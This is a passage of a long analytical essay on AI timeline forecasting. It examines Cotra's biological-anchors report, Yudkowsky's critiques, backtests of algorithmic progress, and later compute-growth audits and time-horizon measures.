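In a written discussion in November 2023, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99 percent of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. That milestone differs from transformative AI, so comparing this date with her earlier date for transformative AI doesn't show exactly how much further she had revised her forecast.

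## 2021 and 2022: the objection that the requirement cannot be known in advance

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long dialogue subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and had been arguing over forecasts like this since the 1990s. In the dialogue he debates imaginary versions of Moravec, of an anonymous forecaster from about 2006, and of Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy.

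McCarthy had long held that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive while the ideas needed to build it were missing. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that a biological estimate had so little bearing on the date that forecasters should discard it, however wide its margin of error. Some of his reasons are much stronger than others.

### One graph and two unknowns

Yudkowsky treated the date of AGI as depending on available hardware, knowledge and the amount of hardware required. Any hardware forecast has to combine all three, but Moravec and his successors had a graph of available hardware and nothing comparable for the other two.

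Yudkowsky invented "Moore's Law of Mad Science" to show that one reliable trend is not enough to predict a date. Under this law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were known to be exactly true, nobody could work out the year of destruction without knowing the minimum IQ today. Similarly, a forecaster with a perfect graph of chip prices cannot work out when AI will arrive without knowing how much computing power it requires.

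The usual reply is that a rough estimate of the requirement is enough. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec argue that an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of Moore's law. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noted that Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain was a hundredth of Cotra's, a difference that "only delays things a few years".

This works if the forecaster estimated the right quantity but got its value wrong. But Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a system, and Cotra thought the relevant quantity was the compute needed to train one. A computer doing $10^{13}$ operations per second performs about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a year. The median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, a hundred trillion times as many. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months would take 70 years to improve that much. Even at the recent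 growth rate of training compute, an increase that large would take 20 years.

Cotra's own dates also varied widely with her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess as 2050, with medians of 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her most conservative. Given that range, an error said to shift the date by "only years" can shift it by fifty years.

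Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He asked "what's the alternative you are comparing to?" and said that forecasts resembling biological anchors seemed to have done fairly well compared with other forecasts of their time. He also found Moravec's 1988 view more reasonable than Yudkowsky's view ten years later.

Yudkowsky had reluctantly brought up that earlier view himself, after a reader of his draft thought he should. In 1999 he had written that "the most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020" (a seed AI is one that improves itself). He counted this forecast among the failures. In 2021 he instead expected no more than about two years' warning. He declined to name a date, though he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. That position may be honest, but it does little to help a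 foundation decide whether to fund a thirty-year research programme.

### Whether knowledge follows hardware

Yudkowsky treated knowledge as an unknown separate from hardware, but Carl Shulman argued in the comments that it depends heavily on hardware. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude since the start of AI research, while the human labour going into the field had grown by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and makes previously hopeless methods attractive. If so, a graph of hardware growth also partly tracks the growth of knowledge.

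Christiano supported this with a comparison from chess. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. An entrant could have won with about 50 times less computing by using software from some twenty years later, or for less than a thousandth of the cost by running the old software on later hardware. By this measure hardware contributed more, but Christiano pointed out that the result depends on the level of play. If the target is the standard of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old programs barely improve however much computing they get.

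Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised this weakness by asking whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each method keeps improving over a certain range of compute, and that a new method mainly extends that range. Researchers tend to find the new method once their compute exceeds the old one's range. Alexander summarised this as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear", and it was one of the two things that persuaded him to give Cotra's report some weight.

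Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different methods. The history of AI offers too few cases to settle whether it does. AlexNet fits Xu's account if judged by the machines researchers used every day, since it arrived about three years after those machines could in principle have trained it. It fits less well if judged by the largest supercomputers, which could have trained it at least seven years earlier. A forecaster who accepts Xu's account still has to guess the delay between sufficient hardware and a working system.

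### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argued that expecting AGI when computers match the brain's computation makes no more sense than expecting it when they match the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. People see that the power comparison is silly because they know how differently neurons and chips use energy. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will, but he expected the difference to be just as large.

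He gave some reasons to think that a good enough design might need fewer operations than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain recognising something at a glance has time for no more than about a hundred steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn. It can also run long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the last, which slow processors can't speed up by sharing the work. Programmers therefore have options that evolution didn't.

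Yudkowsky also thought biology was wasteful, and put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. One commenter disputed this, arguing that cells copy DNA at close to the thermodynamic limit, and that the limit usually quoted applies only to computation that is unreliable or infinitely slow. Another replied that the energy per operation was irrelevant, which seems right, because we can't infer from it how many operations thinking takes.

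Astral Codex Ten has a parody of the whole approach. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The moon travels through space, and he takes it to be 350,000 metres across, within an order of magnitude. The longest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres, and ships double in length every 18 years. To match the moon, they need to grow 1,750-fold, or 10.8 doublings, so he predicts the first spaceship in 2052. His mistake is to extrapolate something easy to measure when he needs someone to work out how rockets function.

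Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described what would make him take the comparison with power seriously. AI would improve systematically as it used more power. Machines would have shown roughly insect-like abilities when they drew about as much power as an insect, and would only now be approaching the brain's consumption and succeeding at vision and speech. There would also be no better measure available. He thought computation met these conditions and power did not.

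That is a good reply to the charge that any resource would do equally well. More training compute lowers a language model's loss by an amount that researchers can predict, whereas making a ship longer doesn't bring it nearer to space. But the reply only shows that compute is worth plotting, not how much of it AGI would require. Cotra still had to estimate that from the brain.

The insects are weaker evidence than Karnofsky suggested. Yudkowsky used almost the same test to argue the opposite. He told an imaginary Moravec of 1988 that if having as much computing power as an animal made it easy to work out how to match the animal, the supercomputers of the day should have come closer to the agility and vision of spiders. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were both relying on rough impressions, because nobody had a scale for comparing a program with an insect.

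### The cheapest method anyone knows

Yudkowsky also claimed to know the direction of Cotra's error. Write $M$ for the set of methods that people know at a given time, and $C(m)$ for the compute it takes to build AGI by method $m$. The hardware requirement is the cost of the cheapest one:

$$R = \min_{m \in M} C(m).$$

New discoveries add methods to $M$, and people rarely forget old ones, so $R$ can fall but hardly ever rises. A forecast of $R$ thirty years ahead that is based on the current best method will therefore probably be too high.

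Yudkowsky's example was a forecaster in 2006 who had added up all the computation that brains did during evolution, got about $10^{43}$ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the figure at once. He assumed that someone would find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution, though he hadn't foreseen that researchers would train large networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. He estimated that gradient descent had since cut the figure by ten orders of magnitude, and he expected more such shifts. Cotra's model did let methods improve, but Yudkowsky thought that developers would switch to a different method instead of carrying out her plan with slightly less computation each year.

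Even if he was right about that, Cotra's figure is still an upper bound on $R$ as long as her method would work. Karnofsky defended the report on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, although he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

The bound fails if the method doesn't work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary opponents then pointed out a contradiction. If the method might never produce AGI, Cotra's figure could be too low as easily as too high, and nobody could know in advance which. Yudkowsky admitted "there's some justice to that" and restated his position as two separate claims, that the estimate provided very little information about the date and that, in his own view, AGI would come sooner. This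 was a real concession, because what had looked like a point of logic became a personal judgement about how fast AI would progress.

Astral Codex Ten also noted that Yudkowsky's repeated comparison of Cotra to Moravec was awkward, because Moravec's forecast had been too early and Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra's would be too late. The formula explains how both errors can happen. Moravec compared a computer with a brain and trusted that somebody would find the program. He had no specific method whose computing needs he could estimate, so his figure was never an upper bound on the computation required.

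Even in 2007, nobody could have estimated the computing needed for a method like Cotra's. Yudkowsky recalls that the leading entry that year for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 separate models. Nobody knew how to make a much larger model give much better results, so its builders didn't train a single large one. By 2020 researchers had methods whose results kept improving as the models grew, and Cotra could extrapolate from that trend.

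Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. He saw no reason to be confident that another method would replace it by 2040, and none has as of 2026.

### The backtest

People can check Yudkowsky's most useful argument, which applies Cotra's assumption about progress to past systems. Cotra assumed that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Roughly one halving separates GPT-2, released in 2019, from the last methods before the Transformer, so those methods should have reached GPT-2's level with about twice its compute. Three or four halvings separate AlphaGo from 2006, so the methods of 2006 should have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky plainly thought both conclusions were false.

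Cotra replied in the comments that he had misread the requirement. She imagined giving a team about the size of AlphaGo's a huge budget in some past year and two to five years to invent what it needed, not rerunning old programs on a bigger computer. Her requirement for that year is the compute the team would have had to buy. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

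The definition is reasonable, since building a working system takes time even when the hardware is available. But it also makes the backtest much harder to fail, because a team that starts in 2016 and has five years may well invent the Transformer, and the comparison would then no longer involve pre-Transformer methods.

Nobody had good data on Yudkowsky's version in 2021. Gundlach and colleagues later provided some by fitting curves to the models they trained, which included an LSTM and a Transformer without the refinements that came after 2017. With training compute $C$ and an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the fits are

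$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + \frac{74.9}{C^{0.089}}.$$

GPT-2 took about $10^{21}$ FLOP to train. The second formula predicts a loss of about 2.91 for a Transformer of that size. By the first formula, an LSTM needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 600 times as much, to reach the same loss.

This is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. With the LSTM's loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP held fixed, the answer would fall to about 150 if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and rise to about 3,000 if it were a quarter larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of more than 200 published results, put the Transformer's advantage much lower, at 3 to 46 times, which is still above two.

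The table compares Cotra's rate with this and other evidence.

| Improvement in methods | Saving at one halving every 2 to 3 years | Saving by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1995 to about 2015, at the standard of Fritz | 100 to 1,000 times | 50 times |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, in runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP | 13 to 45 times | About 20 times |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, in runs of about $10^{22}$ FLOP | 13 to 45 times | About 3,400 times |
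| Language models, pre-Transformer methods to GPT-2 | 2 times | 3 to 46 times, or about 600 |

Cotra's rate is about right for small language models, too fast for chess at the level of 1995, and far too slow for large language models. These errors come from treating an improvement in methods as one fixed factor. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the refinements they tested save about the same proportion of compute at any model size. But the move from the LSTM to the Transformer saves a larger proportion as models grow, and by their extrapolation it accounts for most of the gain in the largest models.

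Yudkowsky was right about GPT-2, but the reason partly supports Shulman. A researcher with a small computer in 2017 would have seen the Transformer reduce the compute needed by perhaps a factor of eight, which is useful but not revolutionary. The larger saving appeared only at greater scale, so researchers could discover it only by using more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in these models to greater scale.

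Faster improvement in methods would hardly change Cotra's forecast on its own. In the simplified version of her model from the previous section, the median for the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2044. If the requirement halved every eight months, which is one published estimate for language models, the date would still be 2044, because Cotra capped the total improvement for this anchor at a thousandfold. Methods would reach that cap in 2027 instead of 2040. Without the cap, the faster rate would bring the date forward to 2033. By the same estimate, methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, so a thousandfold cap was a strong assumption.

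Nobody has run the Go half of the backtest. At the rate Grace found for a mid-range program, sixteen times the compute, or four doublings, would let the program win about 92 percent of its games against the original version. That is a solid improvement, but the best programs of 2006 were weak amateurs. Older Go programs also reportedly stayed below strong amateur level even on large clusters. Both points suggest that Yudkowsky was right.

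### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky noticed that Cotra's median for transformative AI, 2050, was thirty years after her report. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had joked in the 1980s that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years ahead (Platt's law). Another writer, Vernor Vinge, cited the law in a 1993 speech in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky suspected that Vinge had chosen the number as a joke at his own expense, and thought his serious forecast was the range he gave later in the speech, 2005 to 2030.

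The law fits the best-known forecasts poorly. Turing looked fifty years ahead in 1950. Moravec looked ten years ahead in 1976 and about fifty in 1988, when he forecast a robot that would reason better than people. Bostrom looked 35 years ahead when he made his case for superhuman AI by 2033. Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast was for 21 years ahead.

Larger collections of predictions give Platt's law more support. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions and found that over a third put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, a real cluster, though somewhat nearer than the law's thirty years. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line through a similar set collected by AI Impacts and called the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a joke. Karnofsky thought that people were ignoring the graph's outliers.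 Barnett then fitted a regression line, which lay above thirty years, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. When he left out every prediction later than 2100, the median was 25 years. Excluding the latest dates was bound to lower the median, and Barnett called the choice arbitrary.

People evidently do favour dates a few decades off, which are close enough to matter but too far away to be proved wrong soon. That alone doesn't show that Cotra's calculation was wrong, since some distance has to be the most common. Yudkowsky's better point was that she might have arrived at a conventional answer because her model had many inputs that nobody could measure. He was sarcastic about the halving time for methods, which he thought left her free to land on thirty years without meaning to. Defensible inputs gave anything from 2040 to 2090, so a forecaster could get a conventional date by adjusting them until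 the answer looked sensible.

Yudkowsky also predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away. Forecasts have since moved closer. Cotra's median estimate was 18 years away in 2022 and, for a slightly different milestone, 13 years away in 2023. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the usual range of dates as the late 2020s to the 2040s.

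### Engines and the first aeroplane

Both sides of this argument use flight as an analogy. Alexander mentioned that planes don't flap their wings, as an example of how an engineer's solution may use resources quite differently from nature's. Kokotajlo drew a more optimistic lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argued that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency, which people often cite as reasons to think AI is far away, are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce designs with these traits even when a simple, inefficient one would work almost as well for human purposes. He also saw some weak evidence for using the brain's size and the length of a human life as a guide, as Cotra's lifetime anchor does.

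He is right about intricacy. A bird is far more complicated than the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and anyone who had waited to understand feathers would have waited much too long. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted the date of powered flight from engine power for a given weight, the resource that mattered.

| Machine | Horsepower | Weight with crew | Horsepower per 100 kg | Result |
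|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim's steam machine, 1894 | 360 | 3,600 kg | 10 | Rose briefly from its track, out of control |
| Samuel Langley's *Aerodrome*, 1903 | 52 | 340 kg | 15 | Fell into the Potomac twice |
| Wright *Flyer*, 1903 | 12 | 340 kg | 3.5 | Flew |
| *Gossamer Condor*, 1977 | About 0.35 | 95 kg | 0.4 | Flew by pedal power |

A forecaster who plotted power against weight would have expected success in 1894, or from Langley, whose second attempt failed nine days before the Wrights flew with less than a quarter of his power. The Wrights needed less power because they had spent years learning to steer and balance gliders and had worked out how to make efficient propellers.

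The power needed for flight kept falling. By 1977 a cyclist could keep an aeroplane, the *Gossamer Condor*, in the air with about a ninth of the *Flyer*'s power for its weight. Human muscle had always been strong enough, although the *Condor* also needed plastic film and light metal tubing that nobody had in 1903. McCarthy similarly thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for AI.

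Engines still mattered. Given what was known in 1903, a machine with much less power than the *Flyer* would have stayed on the ground, and the engines of a few decades earlier were far too heavy for their power. A careful observer could therefore have used the trend in engines to tell when flight was becoming possible, but not which year it would happen or whose machine would fly.

### How near to success the requirement becomes known

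Yudkowsky also wrote that people had foreseen both aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but could not predict when either would arrive, and that two years before each one, some still said it was fifty years away. He may have been thinking of Wilbur Wright, who later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Similarly, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about ten percent in early 1939, and in December 1942 he led the team that produced one.

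What both men did next suggests that the requirement became knowable some time before they succeeded. This weakens the argument that outsiders with graphs had little hope if the people who succeeded were this unsure. Wright was speaking after a bad season, in which the brothers' glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they tested small wings in a wind tunnel and made better tables. Their 1902 glider flew well, and by the end of that year, a year before their first powered flight, they knew what motor they needed. They wrote to engine makers asking for one of eight horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). None of the makers could supply it, so the brothers built their own, which produced twelve horsepower.

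Fermi's ten percent was about whether a chain reaction would work at all, when physicists were only beginning to measure how many neutrons a uranium atom releases as it splits. In 1941 his team stacked uranium oxide and graphite into a pile too small to sustain a reaction. They used it to estimate how many neutrons each generation would produce per neutron in the previous one if the pile were very large. The estimate was 0.87, and a sustained reaction needs at least 1. Purer materials raised the figure above 1 in the summer of 1942. The team could then calculate how big the pile had to be, and the reaction started close to the layer they had predicted.

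In both cases the builders learned the requirement from a partly working version, either a glider with no engine or a pile whose chain reaction died out. Yudkowsky's pessimism applies to the period before anyone has built such a version. After that, it applies mainly to outsiders. He more or less allowed for this, since he thought a few people at the leading edge might know things about timing that the rest of the world did not.

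Much of Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra was about whether GPT-3 was comparable to the Wright brothers' gliders, which they tested before building a powered aircraft. Cotra treated GPT-3 as a weak version of the AI she was forecasting, while Yudkowsky suspected that its successors would soon stop improving. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss soon tested this suspicion, and the forecast was accurate. However, the Wrights also knew how much lift they needed because they knew what their aircraft weighed, whereas nobody in 2022 knew what loss a language model would have to reach to do a person's work.

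## 2023 to 2026: how the compute forecasts have fared

Cotra's forecast included figures for 2025, so people can check some of her inputs without waiting for transformative AI. She expected a dollar to buy about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by then, and someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run. Together these give

$$10^9 \text{ dollars} \times 4 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP per dollar} = 4 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

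Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ floating-point operations to train. GPT-3, the leading language model when Cotra wrote, had used less than a thousandth of that, so her hardware forecast was remarkably good. Her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive has been much less accurate. By 2026 it looked about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten, mainly because methods had improved far faster than she assumed.

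### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups his model with Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Cotra's because each predicts that human-level AI will arrive when enough compute exists.

In Davidson's model, AI can change how fast hardware and methods improve, which Cotra had treated as given. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task once organisations would profit from handing it over and could set this up within a year. As AI takes over research on chips and algorithms, that research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can do more tasks. Investors also spend far more once AI can do about 6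 percent of all work.

Davidson estimated that full automation would require $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2022 methods. In his central case, going from automating 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20 percent to all of them takes another 10,000 times more. In the model, full automation arrives around 2040, about three and a half years after AI can do 20 percent of the work. Astral Codex Ten gives slightly different dates and says the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

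### Crox's audit

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. The table gives the growth of each input as a multiple per year. The columns for Cotra follow from the trends in her report, and the last column has the figures Crox used.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
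| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Physical compute of the largest run | 5.3 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | About 7 | About 2.5 | About 12 |

Cotra's price forecasts were close, and her forecasts of spending before 2025 were, if anything, too high. Neither she nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. Running the same chips for twice as long provides twice the compute, which may partly explain why physical compute grew faster than spending and price together would suggest.

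The large error is in the rate of algorithmic progress. Over five years, each FLOP becomes three to six times as useful at Cotra's rate, and 243 times as useful at Epoch AI's.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the audit, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 lies between Cotra's rates before and after 2025, and Crox put Davidson's original rate lower, at about 2.5. Whether the forecast is taken as 3.6 or 2.5, algorithmic progress accounts for more than half of the shortfall. The post also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical compute, which is a separate quantity from the forecast.

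Crox also had to change Davidson's equations to fit the data. In the model, each doubling of software research effort brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Davidson had that effort growing by about a fifth each year. To get threefold yearly progress, Crox raised the growth to 2.4-fold a year, since $2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$. That rate isn't unreasonable, because spending on compute was growing at a similar rate, but he chose it to match the progress that Epoch AI had measured.

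### What a wrong growth rate costs

If effective compute has to grow by a factor $G$ and grows $g$-fold a year, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{\log G}{\log g}.$$

Cotra's middle anchors were about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020, so $G$ is roughly $10^{12}$.

| Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Delay from a thousandfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
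| 2.5-fold | 30 | 7 or 8 years |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 5 years |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 3 years |

Astral Codex Ten reports both the rate of compute growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and the rate that it says occurred. Counting from 2020, compute reaches the requirement in about 2042 at the first rate and about 2032 at the second, so using the wrong rate makes the forecast ten years too late. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a forecaster would have to overestimate the requirement about 300,000-fold to make an equally large error.

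This changes how much the long argument over anchors matters. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes Cotra's result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Her weighting spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude, but she used a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. In a later review, Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, said he thought the model was overconfident because it gave the halving times as fixed numbers instead of ranges. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that a complicated-looking model depended on one or two inputs, although he mainly meant Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

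Both criticisms hold up well. If Cotra had let growth vary between 2.5-fold and 20-fold a year, closing the gap would have taken between 30 years at the slowest rate and 9 at the fastest. Instead, in her model, the chance of a date as early as today's common median estimate was less than 10 percent.

### Whether 2030 counts as a success

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this as a good sign for the method. But Crox had changed other things in the model besides the growth rates.

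| Change to Davidson's model | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP instead of $10^{36}$ | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement changes the date more than the faster growth does. Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows by different amounts. Their dates range from 2026 to 2035, and Crox gave 2030 as the mean.

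Crox based the new requirement on his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He estimated their effective compute at $10^{27}$ FLOP and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute AI would need to do all of them. He admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was possible. The curve is also a guess, since nobody has seen AI go from a few percent of research tasks to all of them.

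This is still a better starting point than a brain, because Crox could look at what a real system did. Cotra had no such system in 2020, so his estimate can't show that her method would have worked then. The date of 2030 is mostly a fit made with hindsight. Its agreement with what many people in the field expected in 2026 isn't independent evidence, because they had watched the same models and read the same trend lines. The exercise does show where the original forecast went wrong, and that its structure can produce an early date from reasonable inputs.

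People can already check some of the predictions in Crox's scenarios. The fastest scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In the central one, AI can do more than 20 percent of AI research tasks by then, but research hardly speeds up until 2028. The evidence on whether research has already sped up is mixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that AI was much better at research than he had realised. (METR tests the abilities of AI systems.) But *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI had automated some parts of the work.

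### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest measurement holds the result fixed and compares the compute. If a method needed $C_1$ to reach some level of performance, and a method from $n$ years later needs $C_2$, then progress per year is

$$g_A = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

The AlexNet comparison that Cotra relied on gives an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year, which she adjusted downwards for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that she should have adjusted it upwards, because matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the large savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

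Retraining hundreds of old language models would cost too much, so Epoch AI's researchers estimated progress from published results. They fitted a scaling law that treats a model built later as if it had more compute. In simplified form,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(C \, g_A^{\,t})^{\alpha}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, $t$ is the number of years since a base year, and the researchers choose $E$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $g_A$ to fit the data. Their best estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, which is close to the threefold a year in Crox's audit. The data are noisy, however, and also allow halving times from about 2 to 22 months. That is a range from 64-fold a year to 1.5-fold.

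*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used overlaps in the tests that models had taken to place many models on one scale of capability. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score on that scale falls about sixfold a year. Test scores reflect everything a developer does to a model, including training after pretraining, while loss reflects only pretraining, so an estimate based on test scores should be higher than one based on loss.

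Matching Grok 4's training run with 2020 methods would take about $10^{29}$ FLOP if methods have improved threefold a year, and $4 \times 10^{30}$ if they have improved sixfold. Both figures are well above $10^{28}$, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, so that anchor was probably too low. Her short-horizon anchor has a median of $10^{31}$. Developers are still about 80 times short of it by the lower estimate, but only about 2.5 times short by the higher one. Whether that anchor has been tested therefore depends on how fast methods improve.

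Errors in the compute figures distort these estimates too. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that outsiders' estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone using those estimates would attribute too much of the gain in capability to compute and too little to better methods. He thought algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, methods contribute more than half of the growth if they improve sixfold a year, and slightly less than half if they improve threefold.

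The estimate also depends on the size of the models compared, because some methods, like the Transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, over which the scale of training changes little, so this problem should affect their estimates less than those of outsiders who compare models many years apart.

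### Later training and longer answers

Training compute predicted language models' capabilities fairly well while developers used nearly all of it to train the models to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Many models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

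Measures of training compute don't include the compute a model uses to produce long answers. A model of LLaMa's size does about $8 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, so an answer of 300 tokens takes $2.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Giving the same answer after 30,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many, although the training compute is the same.

Kaplan compared loss with a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

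| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models. They score 15 and 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, and its score is 12 points below o3's. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same thing on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

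A forecaster who had followed only pretraining would have missed an acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis of four measures of AI progress, Epoch AI found clear acceleration in three. On those three, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers introduced better training and longer answers together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

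### Time horizons

One of the four measures is METR's time horizon. METR's researchers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, though later measurements suggest they doubled about every three and a half months for the models of 2024 and 2025. Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. Going from a working day to a working month takes a little over four doublings, or about two and a half years at the older rate and fifteen months at the newer one.

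Astral Codex Ten also uses time horizons to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't transformative. This confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to act in training before anyone can tell whether it did well, while METR's is how long the tasks a finished model can do would take a person. Models that developers trained largely on single tokens and short problems can now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some evidence against the claim that models need long feedback to learn long tasks, which raises Cotra's compute estimates, but it is little help in estimating how large the model has to be.

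Extrapolating time horizons implicitly assumes that compute keeps growing. Crox expected the growth of training compute to slow from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, as the cost of data centres approached what companies could pay. If the logarithm of the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, this slowdown lengthens a doubling time of 3.5 months to 5.3, and going from a day to a month takes 23 months instead of 15. This case assumes that better methods also depend on compute, because finding them requires experiments. If methods instead keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the step takes about 19 months. So even a severe slowdown adds less than a year to this step, but the delay would grow with every further doubling.

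### Differences between laboratories

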